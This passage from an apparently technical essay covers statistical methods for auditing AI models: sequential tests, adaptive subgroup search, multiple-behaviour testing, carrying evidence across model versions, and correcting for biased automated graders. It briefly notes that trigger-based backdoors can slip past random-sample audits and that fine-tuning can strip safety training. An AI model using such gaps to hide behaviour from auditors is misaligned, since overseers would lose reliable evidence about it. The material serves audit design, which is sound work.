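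Past audits can help settle that proportion if the new model resembles the old ones. Where they can't, the two sides could agree to stop only when both priors support the same verdict. In the example, the optimist would approve after 50 clean items, but testing would continue until the sceptic also approved at 138. Those 88 items are a small amount of extra testing if a false approval would do serious harm. A developer who objects to the delay can argue for a different prior, but should have to do so before testing starts. Although the likelihood principle allows an auditor to stop at any time, it doesn't justify choosing the prior after seeing the results.

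## Whether the auditor may choose items as results come in

Every calculation so far has assumed that the auditor draws items at random from the audited population. In practice, auditors follow up suspicious results. If a model gives one dangerous answer about medication, a sensible auditor asks it more questions about medication, and she finds failures faster that way.

If the auditor chooses items as results come in, it is hard to say what her results estimate. Suppose medication questions make up 5% of the population, and the model fails 20% of them and nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 1%, which is the tolerated rate. If the auditor takes half of her items from the medication questions, she sees a failure rate of 10%, and the SPRT soon halts the model. The 10% reflects her choice of items as much as the model. E-values don't solve this on their own, because the halting bet is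 fair only if the model has at most a 1% chance of failing each item, given the record so far, and it has a 20% chance of failing a medication question.

Still, the auditor has found a real problem. She can keep following hunches if she tests a hypothesis about the model's worst subgroup instead. Or she can keep the overall failure rate as her target, draw items at random with probabilities she records, and correct for those probabilities.

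### A null hypothesis for the model and one for the auditor

Zhou and colleagues change the hypothesis. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of the population (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it shows that the model has one. The auditor's null is that her search strategy will succeed, meaning that once she has spent a budget of m items, she will pick only failing subgroups. Rejecting this null means that the model has passed this particular audit.

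Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model answers at least 85% of items correctly in every subgroup. To test it, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random item from it, and bets that the model's accuracy there is only 70%. A wrong answer multiplies her wealth by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the null is true, no choice of subgroup makes the bet favourable, so her wealth is an e-process however she searches. She can report a failure mode when it reaches 20.

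Zhou and colleagues improve this bet in two ways. The auditor can use earlier items to estimate the score to bet on, as in the plug-in method. She can also stagger her stake, so that she starts betting part of it at item 1, part at item 2, and so on. The parts she starts betting later avoid the losses from the early search, when she doesn't yet know where the model is weak.

An auditor who adopts this null needs a new tolerated failure rate. Any set of inputs counts as a subgroup if it is common enough. So if the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, a model with an overall failure rate of 1% always has a set of prompts, making up 5% of the total, on which it fails 20% of the time. If she kept the 1% limit for subgroups, a good enough search would lead her to halt nearly every model that ever fails.

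### Why a pass has to wait

The auditor can halt early but can't approve a model early. Zhou and colleagues prove that before item m, no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null can have power above its permitted error rate. Suppose a 5% test passed some model more than 5% of the time before item m, in an audit where the search never settles on a failure mode. A second audit could pick the same subgroups before item m and only failing ones from then on. The auditor's null is true in the second audit, but the data before item m look the same in both. The test would therefore also pass the model in the second audit more than 5% of the time, which breaks its error guarantee.

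So the auditor waits until item m and then starts a new bet, this time that the model will score above the threshold on the subgroups she picks. With a threshold of 85% and a bet on 95%, a right answer multiplies her wealth by 1.12 and a wrong one divides it by 3. The model needs at least 27 right answers in a row to pass.

The two nulls can't both be true, because a strategy can't settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist. The auditor can therefore run both tests at 5% without a correction. However, both nulls are false when the model has a failure mode that the auditor is too weak to find, and passing the model then doesn't count as an error.

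Passing the audit implies that the model has no failure mode only if the search is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it eventually settles on failing subgroups whenever any exist. Random sampling with a good statistical model of where failures occur can meet this condition, as can some active learning algorithms. But the result holds only as the budget grows without bound, so passing with a budget of 40 items does not guarantee that the model has no failure mode.

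### How the two tests did in experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, using 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated which answers were right and set the threshold at 85%. In three settings the simulated model was weak at chemistry, with accuracies from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest. In a fourth setting it had no weak spot. Each setting had 100 replicates of up to 250 items, and the search budget was 40. The adaptive auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after every item to predict where the model would fail.

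This auditor found the weak spot far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, and did best with both improvements to the bet. An auditor who knew the weak spot from the start needed as few as 15 to 25 items. When there was no weak spot, no method falsely reported one. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well the search would find a subgroup near the 5% minimum.

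The second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information on 28 topics, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotations in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement on single topics ranged from 58% to 100%. With a threshold of 83%, an audit of the average would tend to pass the system, although 11 topics fell below the threshold. Over 40 replicates, the adaptive auditor again detected the problem most often and with the fewest items, apart from an auditor told in advance which topics were weak. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the topics with low agreement, although it worked only from the text of the notes and the topic definitions.

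The fixed sampling plans in the GPQA experiment frequently passed models that had a weak spot. Better searchers took longer to pass a sound model because they kept finding its hardest questions, so a quick pass may mean the search was poor. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming overall robustness when the auditor is weak, and leave measuring the auditor's strength to future work.

An auditor's ability to find bad behaviour can be hard to predict. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave extra material to Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another for bad behaviour. With access to a codebase, the auditor sometimes drew out less bad behaviour, and transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour did not convincingly help. Anyone who reports a pass should also report how often the same auditor, with the same materials, catches a model with a planted fault.

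If the auditor writes the items herself or has a model generate them, as red teams usually do, she can't be sure that they resemble the real population. A failure mode found this way may be rarer in use than the 5% minimum, and a pass applies only to the kinds of prompts she used.

### Random items with recorded probabilities

If the decision depends on the overall failure rate, the auditor can still sample more heavily from suspicious categories, as long as she draws each item at random. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target mixture, which defines the rate to be estimated, from the sampling probabilities, which determine where the data come from. It weights each outcome by its category's share of the target mixture divided by that category's current sampling probability.

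In the medication example, the auditor draws half of her items from a category that makes up 5% of the population. A failure there counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a failure elsewhere counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%, the true overall rate. She can change the probabilities after every item, as long as she sets them before each draw and gives every category in the population a probability above zero. The weighted scores can then go into a betting confidence sequence.

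If her hunch is right, she learns the overall rate much faster, because the variance of each weighted score is about an eleventh of what it would be under plain random sampling. If she is wrong and the failures are spread evenly at 1%, the variance is about 1.8 times as high. Approval becomes harder in either case, because she has to allow for failures that count as 1.9 and so must bet less on passes. Even if she bets as much as the rules permit, she needs 189 clean items to show that the overall rate is below 3%, compared with 99 under plain random sampling. This helps to explain why Hsu and Shekhar found that picking questions uniformly at random was so competitive.

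*CELEUS* (2026) automates the choice of test items from a fixed pool. A lightweight predictor predicts the result of every item. The evaluator then draws items with probabilities that depend on the results so far, favouring those whose predictions are likely to be wrong, and corrects the overall estimate using each drawn item's prediction error divided by its probability of selection. In tests on language models, this method reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluations than the baselines, while keeping its guarantee at every stopping time.

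The saving applies to estimating the failure rate in the pool. *CELEUS* adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the wider population, and this margin depends only on the size of the pool. If half of a 5% error allowance goes to this margin, the pool must contain about 22,000 items to reduce the margin to one percentage point, however many of them the auditor evaluates. For failure rates as low as 1% and 3%, a method that took account of the low variance would need a smaller pool.

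*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) reports that adaptive selection can match the precision of uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the queries. The coverage guarantee is only approximate for finite samples, and the intervals assume a query budget fixed in advance, so an auditor who wants to stop early can't rely on them.

### One overall rate or one for each category

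An auditor might want a valid interval for every category as well as for the whole. Hait compares this stratified design with a pooled one that tracks only the overall rate. In an idealised case with J equally common categories, building the overall interval from the separate ones makes it at least √J times as wide as the pooled interval, and reaching a conclusion takes roughly J times as many items. With ten categories, the interval is over three times as wide and the audit about ten times as long.

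The extra items are worth testing if a regulator needs a rate for each category, or if the mix of users may change after release. With a separate interval for each category, the auditor can recompute the overall rate for any new mix without testing again. If the decision concerns one known population, she should draw items in proportion to each category's share of that population and pool the results.

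A pooled audit would tend to approve the model that fails 20% of medication questions, because its overall failure rate is 1%. An auditor who cares about both the overall rate and the rates in subgroups can run a pooled test alongside an adaptive search for a bad subgroup. If each test halts the model only when its wealth reaches 40 instead of 20, the chance that either one halts a model that is acceptable on both counts is at most 5%.

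### Fifty behaviours at once

Audits usually cover many behaviours, such as deception, help with weapons and leaking private data. If an auditor tests 50 behaviours, each with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and the model is acceptable on all of them, she should expect up to 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

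Suppose she only needs to know whether anything is wrong. Her null hypothesis is then the global null, the claim that the model is acceptable on every behaviour. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study how to test it with k parallel streams of results. Each stream has its own betting wealth, and the auditor merges these into one measure of evidence. The table gives the leading terms of their upper bounds on the average waiting time, for many streams and a small error rate α:

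| Merging rule | Raises an alarm when | One stream at fault | All streams at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | the largest wealth reaches k/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | the average wealth reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | the product reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | half the average plus half the product reaches 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

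With 50 behaviours and a 5% error rate, the Bonferroni rule requires a wealth of 1,000 on a single behaviour. By then the average wealth has reached its own threshold of 20, so averaging is never slower. The product works best when every behaviour shows weak evidence. If all 50 wealths are 1.1, the average is 1.1 but the product is 117. However, if one behaviour has a wealth of 1,000 and the other 49 have 0.5 each, the product is practically zero.

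Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams 1,000 times at a 1% error rate. When few streams were at fault (the paper gives the share as 5% in one place and 1% in another), the Bonferroni and average rules were fastest, and the product rule had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps. With 30% at fault, all four rules took about the same time. With 75% at fault, the product and balanced rules raised an alarm within about 50 steps. Each step takes one item from every stream, so 50 steps require 12,500 items.

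Bharti and colleagues also audited a medical-image model on ten groups of images, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. Its predictions were noticeably biased on eight groups, and the product and balanced rules detected this first. After they corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average rules were fastest, with the balanced rule close behind.

If the auditor scores the same conversations for all 50 behaviours, she should merge the e-values by taking their average. The balanced rule relies partly on their product, which is unsafe in this case. *E-values* (2019) proves that no other symmetric merging rule is essentially better than the average when nothing is known about how the e-values depend on each other.

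### Which behaviours are at fault

Rejecting the global null doesn't identify which behaviours the developer should fix. The auditor needs a list of them, and she may accept a few wrong entries if most are right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong entries in the list, with the share counted as zero if the list is empty. In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2020) propose limiting this rate with the e-BH procedure, named after Benjamini and Hochberg's older method for p-values.

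The auditor ranks the K e-values from largest to smallest. She then finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(αk), and lists the top k behaviours. With 50 behaviours and a 5% limit, the requirement is 1,000 divided by the rank:

| Rank | E-value | Required at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 520 | 500 |
| 3 | 340 | 333 |
| 4 | 240 | 250 |
| 5 | 210 | 200 |
| 6 | 40 | 167 |

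If the other 44 e-values are below 20, rank 5 is the last to meet its requirement, so she lists the top five behaviours. The first is included even though its e-value of 700 is below the 1,000 required at rank 1. She would list none under the Bonferroni rule and six with separate tests at 5%.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof that the limit holds. If the list has R entries, each entry has an e-value of at least K/(αR). A wrong entry adds 1/R to the share of wrong entries, and 1/R is at most α/K times that entry's e-value. The e-value of an acceptable behaviour is at most 1 on average, so each acceptable behaviour adds at most α/K to the expected share. There are at most K of them, so the expected share is at most α. The proof holds however the e-values are related, so the auditor can score the same conversations for every behaviour.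 However, according to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), the procedure is often so cautious that the actual false discovery rate is far below the limit, and it misses real problems.

In an ongoing audit, entries can also drop off the list. Suppose two behaviours have e-values of 25 and 22. At a 5% limit, e-BH requires an e-value of at least 40 to list one behaviour alone, or at least 20 for each to list both, so the auditor lists both. If more testing lowers the second e-value to 15, she has to remove both, although the first is still 25. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, object that an auditor should never lose a discovery because she collected more data.

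With a single hypothesis, the auditor can rely on the highest wealth so far. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that this can fail with e-BH, giving a counterexample in which the false discovery rate is about 1.08 times the limit. In their larger simulation of 200 hypotheses, the rate stayed below the limit. They restore the guarantee by shrinking each maximum, for example by taking its square root and subtracting 1. But this turns 700 into about 25, and a behaviour would need a peak of about 40,000 to count as 200. The auditor loses less evidence by stopping tests of a behaviour once its evidence is strong enough and keeping its e-value from that point. The auditor must decide when to stop as the results come in, and can't go back later to pick the best moment.

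### When an AI auditor proposes the behaviours

Automated auditors often form their own hypotheses about a model. In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the patterns these auditors report are real. Their five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which a model draws too many cats of one colour. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The existing methods, in which a language model judges its own findings, had false discovery rates between 40% and nearly 100%.

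Their first remedy has the AI auditor use half of its queries to look for patterns and the other half to test the ones it reports. The tests need new queries because a pattern chosen for looking striking in one set of data will look striking in that set even if it is a coincidence. They convert each test's p-value p into an e-value by a formula such as 0.5/√p, and e-BH then selects the final list. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target on average, but cut the number of true discoveries by 36%.

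Part of that loss arises because e-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and a higher maximum raises the evidence required for each one. Their method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. This would normally be invalid, since an AI auditor could stop proposing new hypotheses as soon as the current ones looked good. DISCO therefore shows only a rough band for each e-value to the part of the system that chooses what to test next. It also stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50.

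DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same 10% target. Its guarantee depends on an extra condition, which Madras and colleagues expect to hold about 97% of the time in these experiments. They caution that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompt used to find it. Most safety failures are much rarer than the patterns in these tasks, and 100 queries per hypothesis would be too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% rate.

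## Whether evidence carries over to a new model version

During an audit that lasts for months, the developer will usually fine-tune the model, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a successor. The auditor then has several hundred graded items from a version that nobody uses any more. She can restart the audit on the new version, pool the old items with new ones, or test whether the model's behaviour has changed and keep the old evidence if it hasn't.

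A model's behaviour often changes between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked at five version changes in language models that score essays. None passed a test of equivalence, and all five changed how severely the model marked. Developers don't always announce a change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

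### Restarting and pooling

Restarting the audit for each new version requires no assumption about how the versions are related, so each audit keeps its stated error rates however much the model has changed. However, every release then needs a full audit. In the running example, the SPRT takes about 297 items on average for a model with a 1% failure rate, and a developer who updates every week may replace the model before the audit ends.

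Pooling results from the two versions assumes that the failure rate has stayed the same. Suppose the old version had passed 120 items in a row when the developer replaced it. A new SPRT would require at least 145 clean items before approval, but a pooled one would require only 25 more. If the new version fails an unacceptable 3% of items, it has a 47% chance of passing those 25 and being approved, although the auditor had planned for a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable model.

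The auditor can multiply e-values across versions, as she can across teams, but the product tests a different null hypothesis. For the halting bet, the null is that every version so far has had a failure rate of at most 1%. A product of 20 is evidence that at least one version had a higher rate, possibly one that the developer has already withdrawn. For the approval bet, a product of 20 is evidence only that at least one version was below 3%, which is no reason to approve the current one.

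### Why "no change detected" is not enough

An auditor who runs a short test on the new version, and carries the old approval over if she finds no significant difference, will often miss a real difference. Suppose she knows that the old version failed 1% of items, and she tests the new one on 100 items at the 5% level. She would need four failures to conclude that the rate has risen. A version that fails an unacceptable 3% of items reaches four failures only 35% of the time, so she would carry the approval over in the other 65% of cases. Fewer items would make this mistake even more likely.

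In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that made a model 2.2 points worse for one group of users, when the tolerance was 2 points. Each group had 512 examples. A rule that released the update unless it detected harm did so in 92.7% of trials with one group and 99.7% with 32. It missed the harm more often with 32 groups because it corrected for testing all of them, which raised the evidence needed to detect harm in any one. A non-inferiority test, whose null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by more than the tolerance, released the update in under 3% of trials in both cases.

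The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of groups if the new version must pass in all of them. To be approved, an unacceptable version would have to pass in the group where it is too much worse, and the chance of that is at most 5%. An auditor of 50 behaviours can run each approval test at 5% if she requires the model to pass all 50, although she must still correct the halting tests for the number of behaviours. But good models fail more often when there are more tests to pass. On a real data set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had too little data to approve any update, including one that improved average accuracy. Their procedure keeps the old model in such cases.

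A non-inferiority test would save no items in the running example. If the auditor knows that the old version's rate is exactly 1%, showing that the new one is less than 2 percentage points worse means showing that its rate is below 3%. That takes 494 items with one look, the same as a restart. If she has to estimate the old rate from a separate sample, she needs about 775 items from each version.

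Margins also add up. Suppose an earlier audit showed that the old version's rate was below 3%, and a new test shows that the new version is less than 2 points worse. Together, these results show only that the new rate is below 5%. The chances of error add up too, so two tests, each with a 5% chance of error, can lead to a wrong conclusion up to 10% of the time.

### Running both versions on the same items

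The auditor needs fewer test items if she gives both versions the same ones. Suppose she runs 149 items, and the new version never fails one that the old version passed. She can then be 95% confident that such failures occur on fewer than 2% of items, so the overall failure rate has risen by less than 2 percentage points. A new version that behaves identically to the old one will always pass this test, even if both fail a few items.

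Language models are random, so the same version may not behave identically twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that the same version's outputs differed between runs 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If pass-or-fail results varied that much, an unchanged model would probably not get through 149 items without a new failure.

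*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) develops the idea for systems whose errors depend only on which answer they give, such as classifiers. When the old and new models give the same answer to an input, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference in their error rates can't exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree. Auditors can measure that share without grading any answers. If a confidence sequence puts that share below the tolerance, the new model passes. Otherwise, a grader labels a random sample of the disagreements until the evidence supports concluding either that the new model is safe within the tolerance or that it is worse than the old one.

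In experiments on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Audits that did need labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the grader labelled items without regard to disagreement. Compressing a model's final layer, which an engineer might assume is safe, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, and the protocol raised an alarm.

The largest language model in these experiments had 1.4 billion parameters and only classified the sentiment of short texts. Balachandran makes no claim about open-ended text graded by a judge, which most safety audits use. Two refusals worded differently would count as a disagreement, even though both are passes.

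### Betting on whether behaviour has shifted

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare scores instead of answers, so their test also works on open-ended text. They give each prompt to both the old and the new model, and a scoring program rates each output from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ turns each score into a number between −½ and ½, and Richter and colleagues train it to give higher numbers to the old model's scores than to the new model's. Each prompt multiplies the auditor's wealth by

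(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance. With zero tolerance, if φ is 0.2 for the old score and −0.1 for the new one, her wealth grows by 30%. After each batch of prompts, they retrain the network on all the data so far, but use it only for later bets.

If the two models have the same distribution of scores, then φ has the same average for both, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. The tolerance allows for small differences between the models. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. Raising an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm within the usual 5% limit.

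Researchers tested a method for detecting changes in toxicity, using three small models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B v0.2). They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training, saved ten altered checkpoints per model, and compared each checkpoint's toxicity with the original's. With the tolerance for change set to zero, the test detected nearly 80% of changes within 2,000 samples even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer samples for more distant ones.

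The false-alarm test compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models, which with 24 runs per model means at most one false alarm each. A true rate well above 5% could also produce that result, so the proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment.

Next, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and turning text into code, and tested for changes in toxicity at various tolerances. At strict tolerances, the test detected all five changes in every run. The model that changed most was fine-tuned partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less.

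For one of the five models, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at each of two tolerance settings, a rate of 12.5%. Richter and colleagues put the probability of such a result at no more than 8.6% if their estimate of the distance between the models was exact. The 8.6% figure is the probability of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate, and the probability of three or more is 11.6%. Chance and an error in the estimated distance are both plausible explanations. Auditors will also have to estimate such distances when they set a tolerance.

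The test isn't designed to catch isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of not including it. An alarm also doesn't mean the model has got worse. In a separate translation experiment, the test raised an alarm because the second model was better.

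Richter and colleagues suggest using the test to decide when a full evaluation is worthwhile. This is sensible because the test limits false alarms but not missed changes. For the checkpoints closest to the original, it missed the change in about a fifth of runs, although someone had just tried to remove the models' safety training. In those runs, an auditor who kept the old evidence whenever there was no alarm would have treated the model as unchanged.

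### Deciding whether to accept each update

Some AI agents now improve themselves by proposing changes to their own prompts. Usually, the agent tries each change on a small set of problems and keeps it if the score goes up. ZayxShawn (2026) points out in *PACE* that an agent that does this hundreds of times with the same problems will keep many changes that seemed to help only by chance.

PACE is an update gate, a rule for accepting or rejecting proposed changes. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. If the new version is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each remaining problem. PACE keeps a running score, called wealth, that starts at 1. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when only the new version solves a problem and halves it when only the old version does. It accepts the change when the wealth reaches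 20, which takes at least eight wins.

ZayxShawn tested the PACE gate on Qwen2.5 agents with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics, and checked each accepted change on 120 separate problems. In one set of experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent started with a harmful instruction in its prompt, which made one large improvement available. Across the error limits and numbers of problems tested, 33% to 53% of the changes accepted under the usual rule brought no measured gain, while PACE found the large improvement and made no false acceptances.

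In a harder set of experiments, there was no large improvement to find, and the agents' answers were random. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. PACE accepted almost nothing. With each of the two smaller agents, it seems to have accepted one change in three runs, and that change was false.

The experiments used small models from 2024, with only three to five runs per setting. The 5% limit also applies to each proposed change separately, so if an agent proposes 100 useless changes, the gate may accept about five of them. A safety auditor also can't use the gate as it stands. Its null hypothesis is that the new version is no better, so it would reject most updates that leave safety unchanged, and developers usually update models for reasons other than safety. The auditor would need a version of the bet whose null hypothesis is that the model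 has got worse by more than a set tolerance.

### One error budget for all releases

Audit errors accumulate over releases. If a developer makes twenty releases, all with acceptable failure rates, and the auditor runs an independent test on each with a 5% chance of a false halt, the chance of at least one false halt is 64%. False approvals accumulate in the same way when the releases are unacceptable.

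To cap the total error probability at 5%, the auditor can divide that 5% among the releases. For example, release k can have an error probability of 5%/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares of the first K releases add up to 5% × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which stays below 5% however many releases there are.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing a fixed error budget among successive updates caps the chance of ever accepting a bad one. The tests don't have to be independent, because the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. The developer may design each update after studying all the earlier results, provided that each test is still valid given that history. In practice, the auditor should use new test items for each release. Rejected and abandoned attempts also use up their shares of the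 budget, and restarting the process must not reset it. Otherwise, a developer could keep resubmitting an unacceptable model until it passed.

The table applies this budget to false approvals in the running example, using the approval bet on a 1% failure rate:

| Release | Permitted false-approval probability | Wealth needed for approval | Average items to approve a model with a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
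| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 520 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 600 | 695 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 835 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 8,400 | 980 |

Without a shared error budget, each release would take about 326 items to approve. Under the shared budget, the twentieth release takes three times as many, even though the model is no worse. If the auditor knows in advance that there will be exactly twenty releases, she can give each an error budget of 0.25%, which requires a wealth of 400 and about 650 items per release.

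Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, tested a declining budget on AI systems that analyse drug studies and product experiments. In each of twenty runs per system, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive updates. Without checks on the updates, the systems' false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With the budget, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%. Sun and colleagues could simulate new test data for every update, which takes much less work than grading new audit items. They also explain that reusing a fixed benchmark is unsafe because a version could give the right answer on every stored case and be wrong everywhere else.

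A lifetime error budget eventually makes it very difficult to approve updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window (15 time points in its simulations). Once a test leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. The auditor loses the lifetime guarantee but can keep approving good updates indefinitely. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is unlikely if a model's users change over the years.

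### Small losses that add up

Even if every verdict is correct, a model can get much worse over time. Suppose the auditor lets each release's failure rate be up to 0.5 percentage points higher than the last one's, and ten releases in a row each get worse by exactly that much. A model that began with a 1% failure rate would reach the unacceptable rate of 3% at the fourth release and 6% at the tenth. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when they compare each new drug only with the latest approved one.

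Safety can decline gradually over a series of updates, a problem called bio-creep, even when auditors divide one error budget among all the updates. Balachandran writes that dividing the budget this way rules out bio-creep in a certain sense, but the guarantee covers only false verdicts. A model can be correctly judged "safe" at every update and still lose up to the tolerance each time, so the losses can add up.

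Feng and colleagues simulated bio-creep in a diagnostic test with a tolerance of 5 points. The developer kept proposing slightly worse versions, and the approval rule compared each one with the latest approved version. Sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and healthy people that the test classifies correctly, both fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. When the rule compared each proposal with the first version instead, both ended at about 0.78.

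Comparing each new version with a fixed reference has a different weakness, because the model may lose everything it has gained since that reference and still pass. In another simulation, the first version scored about 0.70, and later versions improved before alternating between decline and recovery. The final score was 0.75 under a rule that compared every proposal with the first version, and 0.80 under a rule that required each proposal to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions.

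Alternatively, the auditor can set a cumulative tolerance, say 2 points over the model's lifetime, and subtract each release's tolerance from it. Four releases at 0.5 points each would use it up, even if the model never got worse, because each test shows only that the loss was below 0.5 points. A comparison with a fixed reference measures the total change directly, so improvements can offset losses. But the auditor can run the old version on new items only while she still has access to it, and developers retire models. During the essay-scoring study, one provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'.

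In the running example, the auditor can test every release directly against a fixed reference, the unacceptable rate of 3%. Small losses then can't add up to a rate above 3% unless one of the tests gives a wrong result. This also takes far fewer items than checking each small step. Even if she knew the previous version's rate was exactly 1%, a one-look test would need about 5,300 items to show that the next version was less than 0.5 points worse, compared with 494 to show that it was less than 2 points worse, and so below 3%. The model could still drift from 1% to just under 3%. If that matters, she can also require each release to be less than 1 point worse than the best version so far, which would take about 1,550 items if that version's rate were known to be 1%.

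## Whether an automated grader can supply the evidence

All the methods so far take the pass-or-fail marks as given. Their guarantees therefore apply to the rate at which the grader flags answers, which is the model's failure rate only if the grader is always right. Auditors with thousands of answers to mark often use a language model because people are slow and expensive. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative costs of $0.01 for an automated score and $0.20 for a human review.

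### Certainty about the wrong rate

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of passes, and the model's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the tolerated rate. In 10,000 answers, the model fails 50 times. The grader flags 45 of those failures and 199 of the 9,950 passes. It therefore flags 2.44% of answers, and about four in five flags are false.

If the auditor uses these marks in the halting bet, her wealth reaches 20 after about 500 items on average, and she is certain to halt the model if she keeps testing. She would also eventually halt a model that never fails, after about 1,700 items on average, because the grader would still flag 2% of its answers. With this grader, the SPRT would halt the model with a 0.5% failure rate about 83% of the time, compared with less than 0.3% of the time with perfect marks.

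Ville's inequality still holds, but the null hypothesis is now that the grader flags at most 1% of answers, which is false because its rate is 2.44%. Testing more items only makes the auditor more certain of that rate. Ao and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the best of several systems. If the grader's bias can differ between systems, no number of automated scores guarantees the right choice.

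A grader that misses failures causes false approvals instead. If it catches half of them and never marks a pass as a failure, a model with a 3% failure rate appears to fail 1.5% of the time. The SPRT then approves it about 77% of the time, although the auditor had planned for 5%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditor knows how often the grader is wrong, she can work backwards from the flagged share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For failures, it is

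true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

In the example, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.5%. For a sequential test, the auditor can instead convert the two named rates into flag rates. The grader flags 2.88% of answers if the true rate is 1% and 4.64% if it is 3%, so she tests 2.88% against 4.64%. False flags make the two rates harder to tell apart, so a one-look test needs about 1,250 items instead of 494, by the normal approximation.

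The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If the false-flag rate is 3% but the auditor assumes 2%, her corrected estimate for the same model is 1.6% instead of 0.5%. She would need many human labels to rule out a mistake of that size. Suppose people check 200 passes and find that the grader wrongly flagged four. The 95% interval for the false-flag rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.1%.

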